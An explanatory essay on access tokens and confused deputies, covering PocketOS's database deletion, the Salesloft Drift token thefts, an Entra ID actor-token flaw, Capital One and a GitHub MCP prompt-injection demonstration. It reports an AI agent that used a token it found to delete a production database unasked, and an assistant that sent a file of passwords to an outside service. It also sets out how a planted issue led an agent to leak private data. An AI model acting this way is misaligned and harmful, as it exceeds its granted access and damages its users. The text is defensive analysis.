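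On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, the recovery took less than an hour once Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, stepped in.

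If so, most of the disruption came from the wait. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and Abdelwahab does not explain why. An off-site backup is much less useful in an emergency if the customer can't see it and the host can't promise to restore it.

By 1 May Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's access clearer. Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that works, but its documentation still lists no token that a customer can restrict to particular operations. A newer feature, access groups, limits which projects workspace members can see, but Railway notes that turning it on does not change what a workspace token can access.

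Railway also recommends that agents connect through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a common standard for linking agents to tools. The user approves the connection in a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share. The agent then receives a short-lived token. Abdelwahab argues that because the server offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

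This claim is too strong. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do through that server, but the agent may still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. It can also bypass the server and call the API with a token it finds on the user's computer, much as the PocketOS agent did.

### Agents that use the credentials they find

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a related case that the security vendor NordLayer observed. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, where the company kept its internal documents. The assistant's official MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

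Here a person suggested the workaround, whereas the PocketOS agent looked for a token on its own. It is also less clear that anyone exceeded their permissions. If the employee could already read those pages in a browser, the token may have given them no new access to Confluence. But the company might have blocked the connection to keep its documents from reaching an AI service, in which case the token left another route open.

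In NordLayer's other case, an assistant followed a software project's instructions to get one access token from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords and credentials for two other company systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later encountered a copy of the project without the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables (settings available to programs) and exposed more passwords.

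Both cases come from AI Scout, a security product sold by NordLayer, and TechRadar does not name the companies involved. Two examples from a vendor also don't show how often this happens. The PocketOS case is better documented because the customer and the host agree on the main facts.

They do suggest a better way to calculate an agent's permissions. If an agent can read several credentials and connect to the systems that accept them, its effective permissions are the union of all their scopes:

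P(agent) = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …

PocketOS's agent needed very little access for its staging task, but one of the credentials it could read gave access to the whole Railway account. A human developer might not open the file containing that token for years, but an agent can search every file on the computer in seconds, so it is much more likely to find and use a forgotten token.

### How much was the agent to blame?

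The agent started the deletion without being asked, and finding a token did not give it permission to use it. A human contractor who did the same would deserve much of the blame. Crane also points out that he had taken some care, using an expensive, highly capable model with explicit safety rules. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from either Cursor or Anthropic.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the agent had "guessed wrong with root access". He asked why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker to stop dangerous actions. This is slightly unfair to PocketOS, which had not knowingly given the agent this token, but the company had left a long-lived bearer token in a file the agent could read. That would have been careless even if the token had covered only domains, because removing a domain can take a website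 offline. PocketOS also had no recent backup it could restore without Railway's help.

Removing the token from the file would have stopped this request, but the agent could have looked for another credential. Railway's command-line tool, for example, saves a login session on the user's computer.

Railway probably deserves the largest share of the blame for the damage. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but Railway gave him little help choosing one, and the project token he needed might still have allowed the deletion. Only Railway could have offered a token limited to domains. With that token, its API would have refused the deletion request no matter what the agent guessed.

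The immediate deletion is even harder to excuse. Railway had recognised eight months earlier that people delete volumes by mistake, and it fixed the API within days of the agent exposing the gap. A delay before deletion would not, on its own, have stopped the agent from taking PocketOS offline, but it could have spared the rental firms most of the weekend's disruption.

Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, which would also have given him a chance to refuse. Better behaviour by the agent would have prevented this deletion, but it would not stop a thief who copied the token. Narrowing the token's scope would protect against both.

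## Salesloft Drift and Microsoft Entra ID, 2025: tokens that opened other organisations' systems

The token the agent found at PocketOS gave access only to PocketOS's own account. In August 2025 an attacker stole tokens from the software company Salesloft and used them to copy data belonging to many of its customers. A few weeks earlier, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema had found that a token from his own test organisation also worked in other organisations' accounts on Entra ID, Microsoft's login and directory service for businesses.

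### How a company lets an outside application in

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Suppose Dana's employer uses Drift and wants visitors' enquiries to appear in Salesforce, the online service where it keeps its customer records. To send them there, Drift needs some access to the employer's Salesforce account.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a third-party application a password. If the employer gave Drift a Salesforce password, Drift would have to store it and would get far more access than it needs. The employer couldn't cut Drift off without changing the password, which would also lock out every other application that used it.

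OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, gives each outside application its own tokens instead. With Drift as the application, the process looks roughly like this:

```
SETTING UP, ONCE
administrator -- logs in and approves Drift --> authorization server
authorization server -- one-time code, via the browser --> Drift
Drift -- one-time code, proof that it is Drift --> authorization server
authorization server -- access token, refresh token --> Drift (stores both)

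EVERYDAY USE
Drift -- request, access token --> resource server
resource server -- checks the token, returns the data --> Drift

WHEN THE ACCESS TOKEN EXPIRES
Drift -- refresh token, proof that it is Drift --> authorization server
authorization server -- new access token --> Drift
```

In Salesforce, the authorization server issues tokens and the resource server holds the customer records. Drift never receives the administrator's password, and the one-time code keeps the tokens out of the browser.

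After the setup, nobody at Dana's company has to be present. This is convenient because visitors may write at any hour, but no employee is watching when an extra request arrives.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and their lifetimes

Drift sends the access token with every request for data. The token has a scope and usually an expiry time. Drift uses the refresh token only to get new access tokens, and sends it only to the authorization server. A new access token can have the same scope as the old one or a narrower scope.

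Under OAuth, the issuer decides how long each token lasts. An access token often lasts minutes or hours, while a refresh token may last for months or until someone revokes it.

Hardt describes two kinds of access token. One is a reference number that the resource server uses to look up what the token permits. The other contains the permissions themselves, with a signature that proves they are genuine. The signed kind saves a lookup, but the server then relies on an earlier decision, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Unless the server also checks a list of revoked tokens, it will accept a stolen signed token until it expires.

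Suppose Drift's access tokens are signed and last an hour, and a thief has copied both an access token and the refresh token. If Dana's employer revokes only the refresh token at noon, the thief can still use an access token issued at 11:59 until 12:59. If the employer revokes only the access token, the thief can use the refresh token to get another within seconds. To end the access at once, the employer has to revoke both, and the resource server has to check whether tokens have been revoked.

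A refresh token is somewhat harder to misuse than an access token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for applications that can keep a secret, OAuth requires that only the application that received the refresh token can use it. This helps if the token leaks on its own, but much less if the thief has access to the application's servers, where the secret may be stored too.

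### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

The attacker reached the tokens through Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, the attacker had access to the account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that Drift stored for its customers.

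Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. According to the published summary, the attacker used personal access tokens for GitHub, which are also bearer tokens, and copied secrets as well as code. The summary doesn't include how the attacker obtained those tokens. CyberScoop had noted in September that Salesloft was still withholding such details.

These are the main dates in 2025, from Salesloft, Google and Cloudflare, an internet services company that was one of the victims:

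| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the stolen tokens on Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The attacker exports Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last date Google gives for the Salesforce thefts, which may have gone on longer |
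| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Cloudflare learns that it is affected |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the theft extends beyond Salesforce |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Cloudflare (2025) described the attack in unusual detail. The attacker first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and, over the next few days, counted records and found out how much data the service would release. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from other logs.

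Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste a password or token into their message. Cloudflare searched the stolen messages and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The attacker's main aim was probably to harvest credentials, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the attacks. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A company that had never used Drift could therefore still be harmed if one of its suppliers used it and had kept the company's old support messages.

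Other victims lost less sensitive material. Palo Alto Networks said in a statement quoted by The Record that most of the data consisted of business contacts, sales account information and basic case data.

### What "over 700 organisations" counts

In August, Google's threat-intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By early September, only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025).

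The two figures are compatible, because many companies never announce a breach. But people often drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the larger one. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, refers to the compromise of "700+ entities". The attacker may have held a usable token for an organisation without taking anything from it, or may have tried one and failed, as happened at Okta. Cloudflare refers to hundreds of affected organisations, which seems about as precise as the public evidence allows. The 700 figure doesn't show how many people's details were in the stolen records.

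### Why each request looked authorized

Salesforce had issued the tokens, and each customer had approved Drift's access. When the attacker requested a customer's support cases, they presented a genuine, unexpired token for that customer's account, with a scope that evidently covered the request. Salesforce applied its access rules correctly, and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform.

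It was still a bypass, because the customers had authorized only Drift. A bearer token cannot enforce that limit, since it works for whoever presents it.

The tokens may also have been over-scoped. A chat assistant that creates one support case at a time has no obvious need to export every case. Google's report doesn't list which scopes the tokens had, so it is hard to know how much narrower the scopes could have been, and Drift may have had good reasons to read some old cases. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside applications the least access they need and never to connect them through an administrator's account.

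Salesforce's one clue that the requests weren't from Drift was the internet address they came from. Drift used a known set of addresses, while the attacker used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept Drift's token only from approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried a stolen token on this account and that the address rule blocked the attempt.

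The attacker had a stolen Drift token for Okta's account, as for the others, but a check on the address each request came from stopped the attacker from using it. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop about the failed attempts. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in its advice, but this is good evidence that the check works. Drift had published its addresses before the attack, and Salesforce already supported such restrictions. CyberScoop explains that few companies set them up because the work is manual and needs help from every supplier. The check might also have failed if the attacker had sent the requests from inside Drift's own systems.

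### Revoking what the thief holds

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection. This didn't require anyone to change a Salesforce password, because Drift had its own OAuth tokens.

It was not enough, because Drift also stored credentials for other services. Salesloft initially told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident had not affected them. Eight days later Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Like the PocketOS agent, Salesloft had the combined permissions of every credential it could read, but its credentials belonged to hundreds of customers.

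Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. But some customers had connected Drift with API keys that they managed themselves. Salesloft couldn't revoke these, so each customer had to find its keys and revoke them with the service that issued them.

Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have created new tokens in the same store. In hindsight this was premature, because Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September. Neither Google nor Salesloft reports that the attacker stole any of the new tokens. Salesforce soon disabled the connection as a precaution. On 7 September it allowed Salesloft's other products to reconnect but kept Drift disabled, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

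Revoking a token also can't retrieve data that a thief has already copied. The owner of each credential in a stolen support message had to learn about the theft and replace the credential. Cloudflare heard about the breach six days after the export and finished notifying affected customers on 2 September, so the attacker had a head start of about two weeks.

### Microsoft's actor tokens

Entra ID gives each organisation a tenant, a separate section of the shared service with its own users and security rules. If Dana's employer and the rival firm from the invoice example each have a tenant, an administrator in one should have no power in the other.

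Microsoft's own services sometimes need to act for a user. For example, Exchange, its email service, may need to fetch a document that the user's company keeps in SharePoint. To do this, Exchange can obtain an actor token, an undocumented internal token that lets it act as any user in the tenant when it calls SharePoint (Mollema, 2025, *One Token to rule them all*).

The actor token is signed, and it records which tenant it is for and which service may accept it. To make the request, Exchange wraps it in a second token that names the user and the tenant. The outer token is unsigned, so Exchange can write a new one for a different user without asking Entra ID.

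An actor token lasts 24 hours and cannot be revoked. Entra ID keeps no log when it issues one. The token also bypasses Conditional Access, which companies use to restrict how and from where people log in. Mollema thinks the design should never have existed, and that seems right, because even with every check working, anyone with a leaked actor token could have acted as any user in that tenant until it expired.

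### The tenant check that was missing

The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, was in Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing a tenant's directory of users and settings. It accepted a genuine actor token without making sure that the token was for the tenant named in the request. Here is a simplified version:

```
BEFORE: the unsigned part chooses the tenant

handleRequest(request):
    verify the signature on request.actorToken
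    act as request.user in request.tenant

AFTER: both parts must name the same tenant

handleRequest(request):
    verify the signature on request.actorToken
    if request.actorToken.tenant is not request.tenant, refuse
    act as request.user in request.tenant
```

Mollema discovered this when he changed the tenant in the outer token during a test. He expected the interface to refuse because the two tenants no longer matched, but it accepted the token.

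This is the same kind of mistake that let Dana read invoice 1025, except that it exposed an entire organisation instead of one invoice.

An attacker with a suitable tenant could in principle have acted as a Global Admin, the most powerful administrator role, in almost any other tenant. Mollema excludes Microsoft's separate clouds for national governments, which he couldn't test. A Global Admin can create accounts and grant them any permission, so the attacker could then have reached the organisation's email, documents and Azure servers. The organisation had no setting that would have prevented this.

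Mollema tried the individual steps only in tenants where he had permission, so nobody has shown how quickly an attack could have spread. Microsoft's *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) nevertheless gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. The first version gave it 9.0 because Microsoft had mistakenly rated the attack as complex.

### Three days to a fix

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, the day he found it. The next day, Microsoft asked him to stop testing, and it had a fix running worldwide on 17 July. On 6 August it stopped applications from using credentials stored in a customer's tenant to request actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. Mollema published his account on 17 September.

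Microsoft responded much faster than Vercel did to the Next.js flaw. Its fix was also easier to distribute. Microsoft runs Entra ID itself, so one change protected every customer, whereas the owners of Next.js sites had to install an update.

Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, and its advisory lists the flaw as not exploited. Customers can't fully check this because Azure AD Graph did not give them a log of who had read their data. An attacker's changes usually did leave a log entry, which paired an administrator's username with the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this unusual combination. The absence of known abuse is therefore fairly reassuring about takeovers but less so about data copying, where the evidence depends on how complete Microsoft's own records are.

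### Four questions to ask of a token

A resource server should ask four things about any token before it acts on a request:

1. Who issued it?
2. For which service and tenant?
3. For which operations, and on which resources?
4. Is it still valid?

Lodderstedt and colleagues require checks on service, operation and resource for every request, which is complete mediation applied to tokens. The request should fail if any check fails. The guidance dates from January 2025, and *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that adds coverage of newer threats.

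| Question | Stolen Drift token at Salesforce | Actor token at Azure AD Graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Correct | Correct |
| Service and tenant | Correct | Right service, wrong tenant |
| Operations | Within the scope, which may have been too broad | Anything the named user could do |
| Still valid | Yes, until 20 August | Yes, for 24 hours |

Azure AD Graph failed on the second question. Checking the issuer would not have fixed this, because Microsoft signs the tokens for all its tenants, so its signature doesn't distinguish one customer from another. Any service that many organisations share has the same problem. Railway's scheduling system failed on the other half of the question, about the service, in October 2026.

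The third question gave little protection in the Microsoft case because the actor token had no narrower limit to enforce. On the first question, Microsoft had issued the actor token, but anyone who held it could write the outer part that named the user. A stricter design would have required a signature on that part too.

Salesforce could have asked all four questions about a stolen Drift token and received acceptable answers. For the fourth, a server can only check whether someone has revoked the token, and nobody revokes a token before suspecting a theft. A stolen token could therefore pass, although it arguably should have stopped being valid when the attacker took it. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have solved this if the thief could also use the refresh tokens.

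Salesforce needed to check that the party presenting the token was the one that had received it. Okta's address rule is an approximate form of this check. Some newer tokens allow a better one, because they work only for a sender who can prove possession of a separate secret. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them in the same way. Okta, which was also a Gainsight customer, says that more than 200 organisations had their tokens exposed, and it credits the same controls with protecting its own data again.

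## Programs that lend their authority: a 1988 compiler, Capital One and an AI coding agent

Okta protected its data by accepting requests with Drift's token only from Drift's own IP addresses. That check would not have helped if an outsider had induced Drift's servers to make the requests. A program that outsiders can use this way, without stealing its credential, is called a confused deputy.

The term comes from a 1988 paper about a compiler. The same kind of fault helped a hacker copy the details of more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, and in 2025 it let researchers make an AI agent publish its user's private files.

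### A user names the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years before the paper. He had worked with the systems of Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language feature use in STAT, a file in the same directory. Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could update STAT, and this license allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

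SYSX also contained BILL, the file with Tymshare's billing information. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The system made two authorization decisions, and both followed its rules:

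decide(user, run, compiler) = allow

decide(compiler, write, BILL) = allow

The answer to decide(user, write, BILL) would have been deny, but no code asked for that decision.

It is hard to say which line of the compiler was wrong. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence for the statistics. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

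Hardy also considers making the compiler check the name it receives. It could refuse files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing everything in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file.

### Permissions that nobody has to mention

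The compiler's request to the operating system specified a file name and an operation, but not whose permission should apply. The operating system allowed the request because one of the compiler's permissions covered it.

Ambient authority means permissions that apply without being named in the request. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. Most computers depend on ambient authority. A program that Dana starts on her laptop can usually open any file she can, and the invoicing application's database account can delete any customer's invoices.

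Ambient authority is convenient and causes little trouble while a program works for one party, but the compiler worked for two. It was supposed to use the customer's permissions for the debugging file and its own licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

The first repair was a new system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file with the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse if the customer had named BILL. This fixed the compiler, but some other applications needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

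### The same compiler with capabilities

Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object that carries the permission to use it, like the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder described. Here is a simplified version of the compiler before and after the change:

```
BEFORE: the compiler receives a name

compile(source, debugName):
    debugFile = open(debugName)            // uses any permission the compiler has
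    write the debugging output to debugFile
    statsFile = open("STAT")
    write the statistics to statsFile

AFTER: the compiler receives a capability

compile(source, debugFile):                // the user supplies this capability
    write the debugging output to debugFile
    write the statistics to statsFile      // the compiler already holds this one
```

In the second version, the attack fails before the compiler starts. The user has to pass in a capability for the debugging file, and a user without permission to write to BILL has no capability to write to it. Typing the name "BILL" doesn't help, because the compiler no longer turns names into files.

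Unix-like systems already support something similar. When a user redirects a program's output to a file, the command shell opens the file with the user's permissions and passes the open file to the program.

Capabilities fix something that a narrower licence would not. Suppose the user has no right to write to either file in SYSX:

| Compiler's authority | The user tries to overwrite BILL | The user tries to overwrite STAT |
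| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for everything in SYSX | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Licence for STAT only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Capabilities | Fails | Fails |

The original licence was over-scoped, because the compiler needed to write to one file but could write to all of them. Narrowing it would have protected the billing information but left the confused deputy problem in place, since a user could still make the compiler overwrite its own statistics.

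People often retell the story without the excess permission. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the compiler itself is supposed to update the billing file. Least privilege could not have protected the file in that version, because the compiler needed the same permission that the user misused.

### Objections to capabilities

Critics have several objections to capability systems, and Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, dispute three of them.

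One objection is that capabilities only store the same information differently, so it seems odd that they should be safer. Anderson's table of permissions can be divided into columns, which give each file a list of who may use it (an access control list), or into rows, which give each user or program a list of capabilities. But the table doesn't show how a program makes a request. With access lists, the compiler sends a name and the system looks for a permission that fits, whereas with capabilities the compiler has to pick the permission itself.

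The two arrangements also differ when one program starts another. acolyer (2016), summarizing the paper, quotes its conclusion that access lists cannot give a new process only the permissions it needs. A program that Dana runs normally gets all her permissions. In a capability system, she could give it access to two files and nothing else.

Another objection is that a program can pass its capabilities to anyone, so nobody can confine it. In a system built entirely on capabilities, though, a program can't pass anything to another program without a capability to communicate with it.

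The third is that nobody can take a capability back. The usual answer is to give out a capability for an intermediary that forwards each request to the file. The owner can then end the access by switching off the intermediary.

These replies are convincing for an operating system that keeps capabilities in protected memory. They are less convincing for web bearer tokens, which resemble capabilities but are strings that anyone can copy. The attacker who stole Drift's tokens could use them from a rented server, and Microsoft's actor tokens had no intermediary that could be switched off to revoke them.

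Capabilities also raise practical objections about storage and file sharing. Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but they found that their capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. Hardy had an interest in this finding, since he worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. Another question, raised in lecture slides from Purdue University, is how one user would share files with another. KeyKOS had ordinary directories that programs reached through capabilities, so two users could presumably share a directory.

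The biggest obstacle to adopting capabilities is probably the work of switching. Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got the disadvantages of both, and he concludes that capabilities must be the foundation. Few companies will rebuild their operating systems and applications to do that. But a developer can still protect a single program from this attack by passing it an open file instead of a file name.

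### How Capital One's server gave away its credentials

Capital One kept customer data on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A company that rents a server from AWS can give the server a role, which is a set of permissions for using other AWS services such as storage. Software on the server gets temporary credentials for this role from the metadata service, an internal service that outsiders can't contact directly.

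In 2019, the metadata service gave these credentials to any program on the server that requested them. This is another example of ambient authority, because the service checked only where a request came from.

Paige Thompson, a former engineer at Amazon's storage service, used this to steal data from many AWS customers. The court and charging documents describe roughly these steps:

1. Thompson scanned millions of internet addresses associated with AWS for vulnerable servers.
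2. On some servers, a misconfigured web application firewall (a program that filters incoming web requests) let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
3. Thompson sent commands that obtained the credentials for the server's role.
4. She used the credentials to list the customer's storage folders and download their contents.

The indictment, *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), covers the second and third steps and the listing of folders. Consumer Law Group's *Amended Application for Authorization*, filed for Canadian customers, calls the technique server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly.

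The server was a confused deputy in the third step. Thompson had no right to the role's credentials, but the server did, and it fetched them for her. In the fourth step she no longer needed the server because she could use the bearer credentials herself, much like the Drift attacker, and Amazon's storage service accepted them as valid.

### How many people, and what penalty

In *USA v. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court says that Thompson downloaded the personal information of 98 million Americans from Capital One. CIO Dive puts the total at more than 106 million people. Canadians probably account for most of the difference. The customers' filing puts their number at about six million, including about a million whose social insurance numbers were exposed.

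In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected (OCC, 2020). It said the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving important systems to the cloud, and had corrected the problems too slowly. According to National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*, the OCC also found that the bank's internal auditors had identified problems, but its board had not held managers accountable for fixing them.

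The Federal Reserve issued its own order on the same day, giving Capital One's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved a settlement with customers in September 2022.

A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer fraud in June 2022. The trial judge sentenced her to five years of probation and the roughly 100 days she had already spent in custody. The appeals court vacated that sentence in March 2025 as unreasonably light and ordered a new one.

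### Why a firewall's role could read customer data

According to the FBI complaint quoted in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*, the stolen credentials belonged to a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF usually stands for web application firewall. A firewall might need to save logs to storage, but it is hard to see why it would need to read millions of people's personal details. The role was therefore almost certainly over-scoped, and the regulator's criticism suggests that nobody had properly considered what it could access.

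Capital One's firewall let an outsider use the server, and the server's role could read far more than its task required. Fixing the firewall would have stopped Thompson at step 2. If Capital One had only restricted the role, she could still have obtained its credentials but could not have used them to read customer data.

The other victims give a rough idea of how much the second fault mattered. According to the appeal court, Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations, downloaded data "if the credentials permitted", and stole data from at least 30. Up to about 170 organisations may therefore have had the first fault without losing data. Some of them probably had narrower roles, but others may have had nothing she wanted, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many organisations least privilege protected.

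The excess permissions included creating servers as well as reading data. Thompson used some customers' credentials to create servers and mine cryptocurrency on them at the customers' expense. A role that could read storage but not create servers would have prevented the mining, even if the data was still exposed.

Amazon introduced a new version of the metadata service in November 2019. A program must first request a session token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls and similar software rarely pass on, and then include the token when it asks for credentials. An outsider who can only make a server forward a simple request should no longer get the credentials, but customers initially had to switch off the old version themselves. The new version also does not reduce the permissions of an over-scoped role.

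### An AI agent reads a stranger's bug report

In May 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed that an AI agent could be a confused deputy too. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents connected to GitHub, which stores each project's code in its own repository. Only people the owner chooses can see a private repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

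GitHub offers a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes to code. The agent acts with its user's token, so it can read the user's private repositories if the token allows it.

The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They then posted an issue on the public repository containing a prompt injection, which told the agent to find information about the author and publish it. The rest required only an ordinary request from the user:

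1. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
2. The agent reads the issue that contains the instructions.
3. The agent reads the user's private repositories.
4. The agent proposes a change to the public repository, and the text of the change includes private information.

The published details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released very recently.

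GitHub's authorization checks worked at every step. The user was allowed to read the issue, read the private repositories and propose a change to the public one. The person who posted the issue was not allowed to read the private repositories, but GitHub checked only the user's token. As with the compiler, the check covered the deputy's permissions but not those of whoever had caused the request.

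Arora notes in *Exfil through an approved tool* that a list of approved tools would not have stopped the attack, because the user had approved every tool the agent used. Willison (2025) blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. An agent with only two of the three could not have leaked the salary in this way.

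By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call. A careful user might have wondered why an agent reviewing bug reports for a Pacman game wanted to open a private repository, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that approval protects users only if they check every detail, which becomes tiring when an agent makes many calls.

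### Why language models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which might contain the developer's rules, the user's request, and an issue that the agent has just fetched. Markers usually separate these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this weighting is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism forces the model to treat the issue only as data.

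Text also doesn't identify its sender. When the compiler tried to open a file, the operating system could identify the program making the request, even though it applied the wrong permission. If a sentence in an issue claims to come from the repository's owner, the model can assess that claim only from its wording and the surrounding text. DevClass quotes Willison as saying that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

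Web developers had a similar problem with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and a vulnerable program runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

Telling the agent to ignore all instructions in issues would not work well either, because issues are supposed to contain requests. If Dana asks an agent to fix issue 12, which says the invoice page should show dates in a different format, the agent has to change the format. If a second paragraph in the issue asks for the contents of another repository, the agent should not provide them. Telling these requests apart depends on what Dana meant, which she probably didn't spell out.

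This also limits how much capabilities can help. They would stop the agent from opening a repository it has no capability for, so an agent that held one only for the Pacman game could not have leaked anything else. But if Dana's task requires both a public and a private repository, the agent must hold capabilities for both, and a stranger might write text that persuades it to copy from the private one to the public one. The compiler's code fixed which output went to which file, whereas an agent decides this as it works, partly based on the text it reads.

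Invariant Labs argues that better model training will not be enough, because training can't cover every organisation's security rules. It recommends enforcing rules outside the model, for example by letting an agent use only one repository per session. The company sells software that does this, but its argument doesn't depend on the product.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but one success is little evidence of how often it works. Even a low success rate would be a problem, because an attacker doesn't have to choose a particular victim. If the attack worked on 1% of agents, someone who put the same issue in front of agents at 1,000 organisations could expect about ten leaks. Thompson also found her victims by scanning widely.

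### What GitHub changed

Invariant Labs said the flaw was not in the MCP server's code and that GitHub could not fix it alone. Arora found no official response to the report, and says a user's later request about the problem went stale without an official reply. But GitHub later added three protections, announcing one in August (GitHub, 2025) and two in December (GitHub, 2025).

| Protection | What it does | Would it have stopped the demonstration? |
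| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret scanning | Blocks tool calls involving public repositories if they contain passwords, tokens or similar secrets | No, because a salary is not a credential |
| Content sanitization | Removes invisible characters and other hidden text before the model reads it | No, because the instructions were in ordinary visible text |
| Lockdown mode (optional) | Withholds public issues and comments written by people who can't change the repository's code | Yes, because the attacker was an outsider |

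GitHub acknowledged in August that secret scanning does not stop leaks of other data. Users can also override a block unless they have given up that option.

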